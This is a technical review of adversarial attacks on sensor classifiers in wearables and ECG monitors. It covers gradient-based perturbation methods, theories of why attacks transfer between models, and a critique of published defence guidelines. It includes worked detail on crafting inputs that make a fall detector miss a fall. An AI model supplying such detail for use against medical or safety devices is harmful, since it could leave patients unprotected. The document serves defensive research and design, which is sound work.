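# Defending embedded sensor systems against adversarial inputs: design guidelines and their limits

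## Sensor classifiers and how an attack on one can fool another

A sensor classifier is a machine-learned model that turns a stream of measurements into a label. A smartwatch uses one to tell walking from sitting, a heart monitor to detect an irregular rhythm, and a factory monitor to flag a worn bearing. An attacker can often make these models, like other machine-learned classifiers, give a wrong label by changing the input slightly in a direction calculated from the model. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example.

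Working out the direction in which to change an input requires knowledge of the model, which an outsider usually lacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead builds or obtains a similar model (the surrogate model), computes an adversarial example on it, and uses that example against the model inside the defended device or service (the target model). Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2024), in *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems*, measured such transfers between systems that recognise a wearer's activity, and their system is a convenient worked example.

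### From accelerometer to label

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three perpendicular axes. At 50 Hz, it produces one sample every 20 milliseconds. When a person stands still with a phone at the waist, the axis that points upwards reads about 1 g because of gravity, and the other two read close to zero.

The public dataset *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones*, one of three that Sah and Ghasemzadeh used, holds recordings of this kind from 30 volunteers, who walked, climbed and descended stairs, sat, stood and lay down. The software applies a noise filter, then cuts the stream into windows of 128 samples, or 2.56 seconds. In the version that the UCI Machine Learning Repository distributes, each window overlaps the next by half, so the 1 g reading appears in two of them. With three axes, a window holds 384 numbers.

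Sah and Ghasemzadeh next scaled the data so that the smallest value became −1 and the largest 1. For example, if the recorded values ranged from −2 g to 2 g, the 1 g reading would become 0.5.

The software then classifies the window in one of two ways. It can compute 45 hand-designed features, which are summary statistics of the window, and pass them to a classifier such as a decision tree, a support vector machine or a small neural network. Or it can pass the raw window to a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along the signal and learns its own features during training. Both methods output one label from a short list.

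To change raw readings, an attacker needs control over the sensor or the link that carries its data. To change the 45 features directly, the attacker needs access to the software after the feature stage, and may produce a set of features that no real movement could give, such as a mean larger than the maximum. An experiment on feature data is therefore better evidence about the models than about what an outsider could do to a watch.

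The harm a wrong label does depends on which kind of error it is. If a fall detector that calls for help misses a fall, someone may be left hurt and alone, and a fall can lead to severe injury, long-term impairment or death (Khan, Nogas and Mihailidis, 2019, *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Learning for Detecting Unseen Falls*). A false alarm sends a carer out unnecessarily. *Smart Application for Fall Detection Using Wearable ECG & Accelerometer Sensors* (2022) cites a wearable detector with a sensitivity of 99.3% and a specificity of 91.86%. At those rates, with no attacker, the detector would miss 7 of every 1,000 falls and report a fall in about 81 of every 1,000 harmless events. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between the two errors, and an attacker who wants to do harm will care mainly about causing missed falls.

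### Computing an adversarial example

Write *x* for the window, *y* for its correct label, *f* for the classifier and *δ* for the attacker's change. An adversarial example is an input *x* + *δ* for which *f*(*x*) = *y* but *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, with *δ* no larger than a limit *ε*, the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack seeks a particular one, say "sitting", and is harder for that reason. (In a detector with only two labels, "fall" and "no fall", the distinction disappears.)

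A budget must specify how the size of a change is measured. The *l*∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the window, the *l*2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the original and changed windows, and *l*0 counts how many numbers changed. Most of the attacks below use *l*∞.

The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs the model's loss *J*, the quantity that training drives down and that grows as the model does worse on the correct label:

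$$\bar{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(f(x), y))$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*J* gives, for each of the 384 numbers, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. For small changes, the loss grows by roughly the sum of each change times its gradient. If no number may move by more than *ε*, the attacker maximizes this approximation by moving every number by the full *ε*, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The loss then grows by about *ε* times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. Hundreds of small changes all raise the loss, which would almost never happen with random noise of the same size. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces *y* with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

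One step relies on the gradient at the starting point, and the gradient changes along the way. The basic iterative method (BIM) therefore takes many small steps of size *α* and looks again after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(f(x_k), y))\}$$

Clipping moves any number that differs from its original value by more than *ε* back to the limit. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) calls this form projected gradient descent (PGD), and *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) notes that the two names sometimes refer to the same method. The attack has to compute the gradient at the current point *x*ₖ. Sah and Ghasemzadeh print it at the original *x*, presumably by mistake, because with their step size of *ε* divided by the number of steps, the steps would then add up to plain FGSM.

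Sah and Ghasemzadeh ran three other attacks. The momentum iterative method carries over part of each earlier step, which steadies the direction. The saliency map attack changes the few input values that affect the output most. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that flips the label, by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty that stays positive until the label flips.

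### How much room a budget gives

Data scaled from −1 to 1 span a range of 2, so a budget of 0.5 allows a value to shift by a quarter of the range in either direction. In the invented example, that is 1 g. The upward axis of a person standing still reads 0.5 after scaling, and an attack could change it to anything from 0 to 1, which corresponds to 0 g (free fall) to 2 g. Sah and Ghasemzadeh used budgets of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9. Even the smallest is 5% of the range, and the largest is 45%.

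In their appendix, they play this down somewhat. They put the FGSM change at half the budget per value, but under the formula every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full *ε* unless it reaches the end of the scale. They also note that BIM with a budget of 0.9 moves each value only 0.018 per step, but over 50 steps that can add up to the full 0.9. The BIM traces they plot do stay close to the originals, presumably because steps in opposite directions cancel, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

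### Why the eye is a poor judge

In research on images, a small change is one that a person does not notice. Anyone can check that an altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog. But few people could tell whether a sensor trace of three jagged lines lasting 2.56 seconds shows someone walking or climbing stairs, with or without tampering, and in everyday use nobody has the original trace to compare with the altered one. Sah and Ghasemzadeh conclude that it is almost impossible to recognize an adversarial signal by looking at it without knowing the true label.

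Changes to sensor data can be easier to see in a line plot than in an image. Wang and colleagues changed one pixel of an image by 37.72% and the result was hard to notice, but the same change to one point of an electrocardiogram (ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity) was obvious. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, drew the same pair of data arrays as line curves and as grey-scale images, and the differences were more visible in the curves. Han and colleagues showed two clinicians 100 pairs of ECGs, each an original and a version altered by a PGD attack. The clinicians picked out the altered one 95% of the time on average, because it contained a square-wave pattern that no heart produces. When Han and colleagues smoothed the changes, the figure fell to 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

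Trained people who can see the original can catch a crude attack, but a slightly more careful attacker removes most of that advantage.

Someone who notices that an ECG trace has been altered may still read it correctly. The three cardiologists in the study by Chen and colleagues gave every altered ECG the same diagnosis as its original, while the model got it wrong. An expert can therefore confirm that an altered ECG keeps its true label. Accelerometer windows have no comparable expert, and the doubt about their true label becomes serious at large perturbation budgets. For example, a phone records a drop from 1 g towards zero on its upward axis when its wearer lies down. If an attack produces the same drop for a whole window and the model outputs "lying down", it is unclear whether the model has been fooled. Sah and Ghasemzadeh concede in their closing remarks that an attacker can simply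 send a signal with the characteristics of the desired class, and that any good model will accept it.

Several groups have looked for a better yardstick than *ε*. Chen and colleagues measure how jerky the change is, using the variance of the differences between neighbouring points:

$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \mathrm{var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1})$$

In 81% of comparisons, lay participants judged examples made with this measure to be closer to the original than *l*2 examples. The measure suits ECGs, which are interpreted by the shape of the curve. It would suit accelerometers poorly because tilting the device produces a constant shift, which the measure scores as zero.

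Wang and colleagues compare the altered trace with whole classes. Their camouflage coefficient divides its distance from the average trace of its true class by its distance from the average trace of the class the model assigned, after adjusting each distance for how spread out that class is. A value above 1 means that the trace now lies nearer the wrong class, so the new label is hardly a mistake. This directly addresses the lying-down problem, but the average may be a poor guide for walking because windows that start at different points of the stride tend to cancel out when averaged. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) confines the change to short, informative stretches of the signal and to high frequencies, on the view that rapid oscillation is less visible than the near-square waves of FGSM. Han and colleagues also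 smoothed their changes to make them less visible. This work has not produced an agreed definition of an imperceptible change to a signal, and reports of transfer experiments often give only an *l*∞ budget.

### Counting successes

The success score is the percentage of adversarial examples that fool the target model, counting only inputs that it classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a target model correctly labels 850 of 1,000 windows. After the attacker alters the windows, the model mislabels 510 of those 850. The untargeted success score is 510 / 850, or 60%.

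The score for a targeted attack towards "sitting" must also exclude windows that the model already labelled "sitting" before the attack. If there were 150 such windows among the 850, 700 remain. If the model labels 84 of those "sitting" after the attack, the score is 12%.

*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020), the preprint of the same study, defined the score without this exclusion, as the share of all examples that were wrongly labelled. An attacker who changed nothing would therefore score 15% against the model above.

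### What the attacker can reach

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, covers white-box evasion, black-box evasion and attack transferability under separate headings in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Distinguishing four positions is useful for sensor systems.

An attacker with white-box access knows the target model's structure and weights, so they can run FGSM or BIM on it directly and don't need a similar model.

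An attacker who uses a surrogate model has full knowledge of that model, perhaps trained on a public dataset, and hopes that inputs that fool it will also fool the target classifier.

In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target model and observes the labels it returns. Methods such as Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump use only these labels to follow the border between two classes. Wang and colleagues call both methods extremely time-consuming, and describe transfer attacks as reasonably quick but unreliable. An attacker can also use the labels to train a surrogate, which is called model extraction. Sah and Ghasemzadeh assume an attacker who has a surrogate and may also query the target.

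Finally, the attacker can buy the product and extract the model from it. If every unit carries the same model, the attacker then has white-box access to all of them, and an attack computed on the purchased unit is a cross-device attack on the rest.

An attacker who knows a model must still get the adversarial change into the signal. Chen and colleagues suggest three people who might do this: a cardiologist who alters recordings to deceive an insurer's checking system, a hacker who intercepts data between a wearable patch and the cloud, and an intruder who injects electromagnetic interference near the patient.

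A defence against transfer tries to make the target model's mistakes differ from those of the surrogate model on which the attacker crafts inputs. It does not protect against an attacker with white-box access to the target, or against a pure query attack, which does not depend on similarity between models. If an attacker buys a device and copies its model, the defence can help only when other units carry different models, because the copy is then only a good surrogate for them.

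Engineers and researchers have proposed many measures with this or a similar aim. Designers can train on data from more varied users, settings, sensor positions and devices, keep the training data private, or clean and transform signals before they reach the model. They can also personalise models or use adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Other options are to combine different types of model in one system, put a different model on each device, or store the model at low precision (a quantised model). Certified robustness provides a proof that no change below a stated size can alter a given prediction.

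## Why attacks transfer: theory and what it predicts

How much the measures just listed can achieve depends on why separately trained models make the same mistakes. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the features that models learn, the directions in which an input is vulnerable, and the gradients that an attack follows. These explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. The evidence for them comes from images and malware, so applying them to sensor signals is an inference.

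### Shared fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do help to classify inputs. For them a feature is any function *h* that turns an input into a number, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With the two possible labels *y* written as +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

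$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot h(x)] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation *γ* > 0 survives the worst change *δ* in the set Δ(*x*) that the attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot h(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A non-robust feature is useful for prediction, but an attack can remove or reverse its correlation with the correct label. In a walking detector, the large rise and fall of each step would probably be robust, while a faint ripple that happens to be more common in walking data would not. Ordinary training favors any useful feature, so a model relies on both kinds. Two models trained on samples from the same population are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, and a change that reverses one of these shared features misleads both models.

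Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features carry real information using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each image slightly so that a standard model assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. A dog that the model now classified as a cat was labelled "cat" in the new training set, though to a human it still looked like a dog. A new model trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images when the new labels were chosen at random, and 43.7% when all images from the same original class received the same wrong label. Training on the original data gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%.

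The lower figure is the stronger evidence. With random labels, the alterations may have included traces of the robust features, which would have raised the score a little. With fixed wrong labels, the robust features pointed to the wrong class throughout, so they could only have lowered the score.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network architectures on such a mislabelled set, built with one standard network. The architectures that learned more from the set were also fooled more often by that network's adversarial examples. The theory predicts this correlation, though five points are weak evidence for it. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other kinds of adversarial example exist, and mention some that do not transfer, which another researcher built to avoid fragile features.

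The fragile features may be harder to remove than the definitions suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rest on the same underlying patterns as robust ones.

Transfer also requires both models to take the same inputs. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports strong transfer between image classifiers when the attack altered the images, and little or none when it altered the numbers inside the network, which each network arranges differently. An attacker who alters a raw accelerometer window, or the 45 hand-designed features computed from it, is changing inputs that every model for the task may share.

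### Shared directions

An input usually has many adversarial directions. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to count them by looking for mutually perpendicular changes that each fooled the model. Suppose a change succeeds if it achieves at least a fraction *α* of the loss increase that the best direction gives. Under a linear approximation, the number of perpendicular changes that succeed is then at most 1/*α*², rounded down, or the number of input values if that is smaller. For example, if a fifth of the best increase is enough, up to 25 perpendicular changes can succeed. An attacker who can change the input by more than the best direction requires therefore has many directions to choose from, and can still use the others if a defence blocks one.

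For two fully connected networks that read handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 such directions on the surrogate, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the surrogate's directions fooled the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, they found an average of 15.18 directions on the surrogate, and only 2.24 transferred, but random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

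They also measured the distance from an input to the boundary where a model's label changes. In an adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was about 1.64 from the input on average, and the boundary of a second, undefended network was only 0.32 from the surrogate's. An attacker who overshoots the surrogate's boundary by a fifth will typically cross both. Adversarial training of the target widened the gap between the boundaries to 0.63, still far too little to stop an attack with a budget of 5.

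It is less clear that adversarial examples in general fill a small shared space. *PubDef* (2023) later computed 264 transfer attacks on each of three images and looked for a few directions that would account for most of the variation. It found some evidence of such directions for attacks computed on robustly trained models.

Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which transfer fails. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between the two more than 60% of the time. They then changed two central pixels in the images so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use that pattern, because neither pixel alone distinguishes the digits, but the quadratic model learned to rely on it. Both models remained easy to fool, but the attack on one no longer worked on the other.

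So a vulnerable model can still resist transferred attacks if it relies on different features from the surrogate. The example is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way. An attacker who knows both types of model can also apply both changes at once, and doing so fooled both models.

### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turn the question into a calculation. Write *g* for the gradient of the target's loss *J* at the original input, *ĝ* for the surrogate's gradient there, and *δ̂* for the change computed on the surrogate. For small changes, the target's loss rises by about

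$$\Delta J \approx \hat{\delta}^{\top} g$$

If the budget limits the Euclidean (*l*2) size of the change, the attacker steps a distance *ε* along *ĝ*, and the formula becomes

$$\Delta J \approx \varepsilon \, \lVert g \rVert_2 \, \cos(\hat{g}, g)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A white-box attacker has a cosine of 1 by definition, so the cosine gives the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. For the *l*∞ budgets used in most sensor experiments, the attacker can take an FGSM step on the surrogate (a sign attack), which gives

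$$\Delta J \approx \varepsilon \sum_i g_i \, \mathrm{sign}(\hat{g}_i) \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i \lvert g_i \rvert$$

The right-hand side is the white-box effect, so a defender can reduce the damage by making the target's gradient smaller or by making it point in a different direction from the surrogate's.

Demontis and colleagues also consider how much the surrogate's loss at a given point varies when the attacker trains it on a different sample. This quantity depends on the surrogate alone. A very flexible surrogate has a jagged loss, and the attack may stop at a peak that no other model has. Surrogates kept simple during training have smoother losses, and attacks computed on them transferred better. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) supports this for neural networks. The surrogate's smoothness and its gradient similarity to the target together explained nearly as much of the variation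 in attack success as four factors did.

The main test used handwritten 8s and 9s, with 5,900 images for the target, another 5,900 for the surrogate and no queries. The better the gradients lined up, the closer a transferred attack came to the white-box result. Among models of the same type, those with smaller gradients were harder to fool. (Gradient sizes cannot be compared between types. One logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all and was not the most vulnerable.)

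An attack computed on other models fooled random forests, which are collections of decision trees, with small changes, even though trees have no gradient. One tree separated 8s from 9s by checking whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. When Demontis and colleagues attacked malware detectors and could alter only a few features, the forests held up much better because the attack was unlikely to change a decisive feature in every tree. For sensor systems that run trees on hand-designed features, an attacker who can shift every feature a little is therefore more dangerous than one who can change two or three.

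### A linear example

Suppose a fall detector computes a score as a weighted sum of four numbers, with weights (2, 1, −1, 0.5), and reports a fall when the score is positive. A real fall scores 0.6, which is its margin. The attacker wants the detector to miss this fall.

With white-box access, the attacker lowers the first, second and fourth numbers by *ε* and raises the third by *ε*. The score falls by (2 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)*ε* = 4.5*ε*, so the attack succeeds once *ε* exceeds 0.6 / 4.5, or about 0.13.

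Suppose the attacker has only a surrogate with weights (1.5, −0.5, −1, 1). Its second weight has the wrong sign, so the attacker raises the second number instead of lowering it. The target's score now falls by (2 − 1 + 1 + 0.5)*ε* = 2.5*ε*, and the budget needed rises to 0.6 / 2.5 = 0.24.

Because of the mismatch, the attack needs a budget 1.8 times as large to succeed. The mismatch protects the detector against budgets between 0.13 and 0.24, but not against larger ones. To stop the attack at every budget, the two models would have to disagree on weights that make up at least half of the total, or 2.25 of the 4.5. Here those weights make up 1. If the surrogate had also had the wrong sign on the first weight, the attack would have raised the detector's score.

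The same arithmetic applies to a window of 384 numbers. If all the target's weights were equal in size and the surrogate matched 60% of their signs, the transferred attack would have 20% of the white-box effect and need five times the budget to match it. If a white-box change of 0.02 were enough to fool the target, a transferred attack would need a change of 0.1, the smallest budget that Sah and Ghasemzadeh used in their wearable experiments.

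### Does different training give different gradients?

*On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024) uses gradient alignment to argue for heterogeneity. In the proposed system, each node trains a model on its own data with its own settings, and the system averages the models' outputs. Two propositions support the design.

Proposition 1 concerns training. If one model has the weights *θ* and another, trained with a different architecture, optimiser, learning rate or similar setting, has the weights *θ̂*, then their gradients differ by more than some amount *γ* when summed over a set of inputs:

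$$\sum_{x} \lVert \nabla_x J(y, x, \theta) - \nabla_x J(y, x, \hat{\theta}) \rVert_2 > \gamma$$

According to Proposition 2, the cosine between the surrogate's and the target's gradients measures transferability. The derivation is essentially the *l*2 formula above. Together, the propositions are meant to show that heterogeneity reduces transfer.

Proposition 1 does not establish the condition that Proposition 2 needs. It is an expectation about how training behaves, with no value given for *γ* and no proof that any particular setting will produce it. Even if it holds, it concerns the distance between gradients, while Proposition 2 depends on their difference in direction. In the fall-detector example, a surrogate with the weights (4, 2, −2, 1) is 2.5 away from the target's weights, but its attack transfers perfectly because it points in exactly the same direction. The surrogate that got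 a sign wrong is closer to the target, at a distance of 1.7.

Proposition 2 assumes that the loss is linear over the whole change and that the attacker takes a single *l*2 step. For a sign attack, the cosine is only a rough guide. In the fall-detector example it is 0.75, but the transferred attack keeps only 56% of the white-box effect. The cosine also leaves out the size of the target's gradient, so two targets with the same cosine can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are.

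Andreina and colleagues measured the cosines, and the results support only part of the argument. The average similarity to the surrogates was 0.028 with three nodes, 0.029 with five and 0.020 with seven. Proposition 1 depends on similarity falling as the architectures, optimisers and schedules become more varied, but the measurements showed no distinct trend of this kind. Similarity did fall overall as the number of nodes grew. However, the nodes divided one dataset between them, so adding nodes left each with less data, and that alone could make their gradients less alike.

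The absolute values are also hard to reconcile with the formula. A cosine of 0.020 should leave the attacker 2% of the white-box effect, yet with seven nodes the attacks changed the label of about 27% of images. The gradient at the original input is probably a poor predictor of the effect of an attack that uses several surrogates and ends up some distance from that input.

Other differences between models may matter more than the choice of optimiser. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared detectors for faked faces and found that transfer depended heavily on the relationship between surrogate and target, and that shared pretraining was strongly associated with transfer. If two manufacturers fine-tune the same public model, their products may be more similar than their specifications indicate.

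### What more data does

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compare how many training examples a model needs for ordinary accuracy and for accuracy under attack. They use a population simple enough for proofs. An input has *d* numbers, and its label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input equals *yθ*\* plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation *σ* on each number:

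$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \lVert \theta^* \rVert_2 = \sqrt{d}$$

A typical entry of *θ*\* is therefore about 1 in size. The noise may be much larger, up to a constant times *d*^(1/4), but it averages out across many numbers.

In this population, a classifier trained on one labelled example errs, with high probability, on at most 1% of new inputs. Its weights are that example multiplied by its label. Resisting an *l*∞ attacker takes more examples. Averaging the labelled examples gives at most 1% error under attack if their number *n* is at least a constant times *ε*²√*d*, for attack budgets *ε* up to 1/4 that are not very small. If *n* is below a constant times *ε*²√*d* / log *d*, every learning method has an expected error under attack close to one half, about what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

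For a fixed budget, the extra data needed therefore grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs. That root is about 20 for a window of 384 numbers and 100 for one of 10,000. The constants are unknown, so a manufacturer can't simply multiply the size of its dataset by these figures.

The proof implies that when data are this scarce, attacks transfer between types of model. Given the training examples, a single change for each class defeats every learning method that uses them. The same attack therefore works against a decision tree, a support vector machine and a neural network trained on those examples. An attacker who has the examples doesn't need to know which type of model the defender chose.

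The number of extra training examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose numbers are all +1 or −1. Rounding each number to the nearer value before classifying undoes any change smaller than 1, and one training example is again enough. Rounding helped on scanned digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on colour photographs. Accelerometer readings vary continuously, so they probably resemble the photographs in this respect.

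More data should thus make a target sturdier, but the same Gaussian population shows why it can also make two models more alike. Suppose that defender and attacker each average *n* examples of their own. Each average is *θ*\* plus noise, and the noise shrinks as *n* grows. Since the two sets of noise are independent, the cosine between the resulting weights is about

$$\frac{n}{n + \sigma^2}$$

This calculation follows from Schmidt and colleagues' set-up, though they do not make it themselves. The table uses *d* = 10,000 and *σ* = 5, with every entry of *θ*\* equal to +1 or −1. Each budget is the one at which a sign attack reduces a typical input's score to zero.

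| Examples on each side | Cosine between the models | White-box budget | Transfer budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 6.3 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 225 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With one training example each, both models are mostly noise. The target is easy to attack directly, but the surrogate provides little information about it. As the training data grow, a direct attack requires a larger change to the input and a transferred attack requires a smaller one, until both require a change of size 1. A change of that size moves the input to the midpoint between the classes, where even a perfect classifier could only guess.

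In this example, the transfer budget depends only on the attacker's data. An attacker with one example needs a budget of 6.3 whether the defender has one example or 225. Keeping data private therefore helps only while the attacker cannot collect enough similar data elsewhere. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) notes that attackers on commercial services usually have much smaller datasets than the provider, but can enlarge them by adding altered copies of their images. In the digit experiment by Demontis and colleagues, attacks built on surrogates trained on a fifth of the data transferred about as well as attacks built on surrogates trained on all of it.

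The calculation also assumes that the attacker and defender sample the same population. If the defender trains on one wearer whose movements differ from everyone else's, the two models must learn different vectors *θ*\*, and more data cannot raise their alignment above the cosine between those vectors. How closely transfer follows the overlap in data is an empirical question, and *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) treats the link as a common assumption that needs testing.

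### Predictions for each measure

Theory makes its most conflicting predictions about adversarial training. It should make the target less sensitive to small changes, but it may also push different models towards the same robust features. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the input regions to which image classifiers are sensitive. The similarity was near zero for most pairs of models but consistently positive between adversarially trained ones, even with different architectures. Attacks also transferred better among the adversarially trained models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 architectures adversarially and found that adversarial examples made with these models transferred significantly better than those made with ordinary models. If the target is adversarially trained, an attacker may therefore do best with a surrogate that is too.

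| Measure | What theory predicts for transfer attacks | What experiments must settle |
|---|---|---|
| More varied training data | A sturdier target, but closer alignment with surrogates trained on similarly varied data | Which effect is larger |
| Private data | A less accurate surrogate, until the attacker has enough similar data | How much public data is enough |
| Personalised models | A limit on alignment, if the wearer's signals really differ | How far a model moves from the shared version it started from |
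| Adversarial training | A smaller effect per unit of budget, with closer alignment to other robust models | Whether the gain survives a robust surrogate |
| Mixed model types | Protection where the types rely on different features, and little where they share scarce data | How much the features overlap in sensor data |
| A different model on each device | A higher budget for cross-device attacks, in proportion to the misalignment | How misaligned the devices' models are |
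| Signal cleaning | Wasted budget wherever the filter removes the change | Whether an attacker who knows the filter can avoid it |
| Quantised models | Little protection, since rounding rarely reverses the sign of a large weight | Whether very low precision behaves differently |
| Certified robustness | Full protection below the certified size, whichever surrogate the attacker uses | Whether that size covers realistic attacks |

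The predictions concern directions of change, and they are weakest at large budgets. The gradient formula describes small changes around one input, but a neural network's gradient may change completely over the larger budgets used in the wearable experiments. None of the three accounts predicts the alignment between, for example, a decision tree on 45 features and a convolutional network on raw windows, so that alignment has to be measured on real recordings.

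## Transfer experiments on wearables and the guidelines drawn from them

Sah and Ghasemzadeh made such measurements on recordings from 47 people. Both the preprint and the journal version of their study end with guidelines for designers. They acknowledge that they did not evaluate any defence. They inferred each guideline from cases in which an attack happened to transfer badly.

### Three datasets and four kinds of transfer

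The UCI dataset described above supplied 10,299 windows, all recorded in a laboratory. In MHEALTH, ten people did 12 activities wearing identical accelerometers on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. Sah and Ghasemzadeh dropped one activity that had few examples and used 5,133 windows. For Daily Log, seven people went about their ordinary routines with a phone and a smartwatch, and placed the devices wherever they liked. Sah and Ghasemzadeh randomly selected 16,434 windows, with equal numbers for each of six activities, and applied no noise filter.

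The surrogate and the target differed in model type, users, body position or the whole dataset. To compare model types, Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained six kinds of classifier on the 45 hand-designed features and computed the attacks on a small neural network, with a budget of 0.5. In the other tests, both models were convolutional networks of the same design, with raw windows as input, and the budget ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. Targeted attacks were usually designed to produce the label "sitting".

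The table gives the highest success score among the five attacks. The last column shows the target's accuracy on the surrogate's unaltered data.

| Surrogate → target | Untargeted | Targeted | Target's accuracy on the surrogate's clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network → five other model types, UCI | 89.90% | 69.14% | same dataset |
| Same, MHEALTH | 89.50% | 76.77% | same dataset |
| Same, Daily Log | 82.96% | 27.01% | same dataset |
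| Half the users → other half, UCI | high | low | 62.43% |
| Same, MHEALTH | high | low | 81.37% |
| Same, Daily Log | lower | 0% | 34.09% |
| Right wrist → chest | over 90% | up to 80% | 23.58% |
| Chest → left ankle | up to 40% | almost 0% | 18.75% |
| Left ankle → right wrist | up to 98% | 0% | 19.89% |
| UCI → MHEALTH | 40.23% | 0% | not given |
| Daily Log → UCI | 82.52% | 11.70% | not given |
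| MHEALTH → Daily Log | 39.98% | 0% | not given |

Untargeted attacks transferred in most of these cases, but targeted attacks transferred in few. Success also depended heavily on the attack method. The momentum method was often the strongest. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the UCI surrogate every time but the MHEALTH target in only 0.03% of cases. It is designed to find the smallest change that works, so its inputs land just past the surrogate's decision boundary and rarely cross a boundary that lies further away. A manufacturer who tested a product with only this attack would wrongly conclude that transfer was no threat.

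The preprint and the journal version define the success score differently but report the same scores, which fit the journal's definition. The support vector machine mislabelled 23.6% of UCI's clean test windows, yet the Carlini-Wagner attack scored only 7.57% against it, which would hardly be possible if ordinary errors counted toward the score.

### Decision trees and nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a window the label that is most common among the most similar training windows. Sah and Ghasemzadeh found that this method and decision trees resisted targeted attacks better than the other types of classifier. In the preprint, they also recommended both for wearables. The scores for the momentum attack can be used to check this recommendation. Each cell gives the untargeted score, then the targeted score.

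| Target | UCI | MHEALTH | Daily Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 86% / 21% | 85% / 8% | 83% / 7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 88% / 31% | 81% / 48% | 58% / 10% |
| Random forest | 90% / 55% | 86% / 1% | 59% / 6% |
| Logistic regression | 85% / 69% | 79% / 77% | 59% / 27% |
| Support vector machine | 86% / 59% | 79% / 51% | 57% / 1% |

The claim about targeted attacks holds well on UCI but less well on MHEALTH, where nearest neighbours did about as badly as the support vector machine. On Daily Log, the support vector machine was the hardest to fool.

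Both versions of the study extend the claim to untargeted attacks, but there the claim does not match the scores. On Daily Log, each of the five attacks fooled the decision tree more often than any of the other four targets. Even the Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes tiny changes, fooled the tree in 39% to 51% of cases across the three datasets, compared with 3% to 8% for the support vector machine. A very small change can move a feature across a tree's threshold, as in the digit experiment by Demontis and colleagues.

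In a detector with only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, so the untargeted score is the relevant one. A designer who chose a decision tree for a fall detector because of its targeted scores would be relying on the wrong figures.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh also argued for these model types because attacks computed on them are weak. Attacks computed on the tree fooled the tree itself about 40% of the time and transferred poorly. But attacks computed on the nearest-neighbour model fooled all six types between 77% and 90% of the time, about as often as attacks computed on the neural network. Attackers can also choose a surrogate of a different type from the target. The preprint adds that attacks on such models need a lot of computation, which sensor systems lack, but an attacker can compute them on an ordinary computer. The journal version keeps the finding but recommends personalised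 models instead.

### Body position

Sah and Ghasemzadeh conclude that attacks transfer well between sensors worn close together, such as wrist and chest, and badly between sensors worn far apart. Their results for targeted attacks fit this conclusion, with scores of up to 80% from wrist to chest and almost zero in the two pairs that involve the ankle. The untargeted results do not fit, since the highest score of the three pairs, 98%, was between the ankle and wrist, which are far apart.

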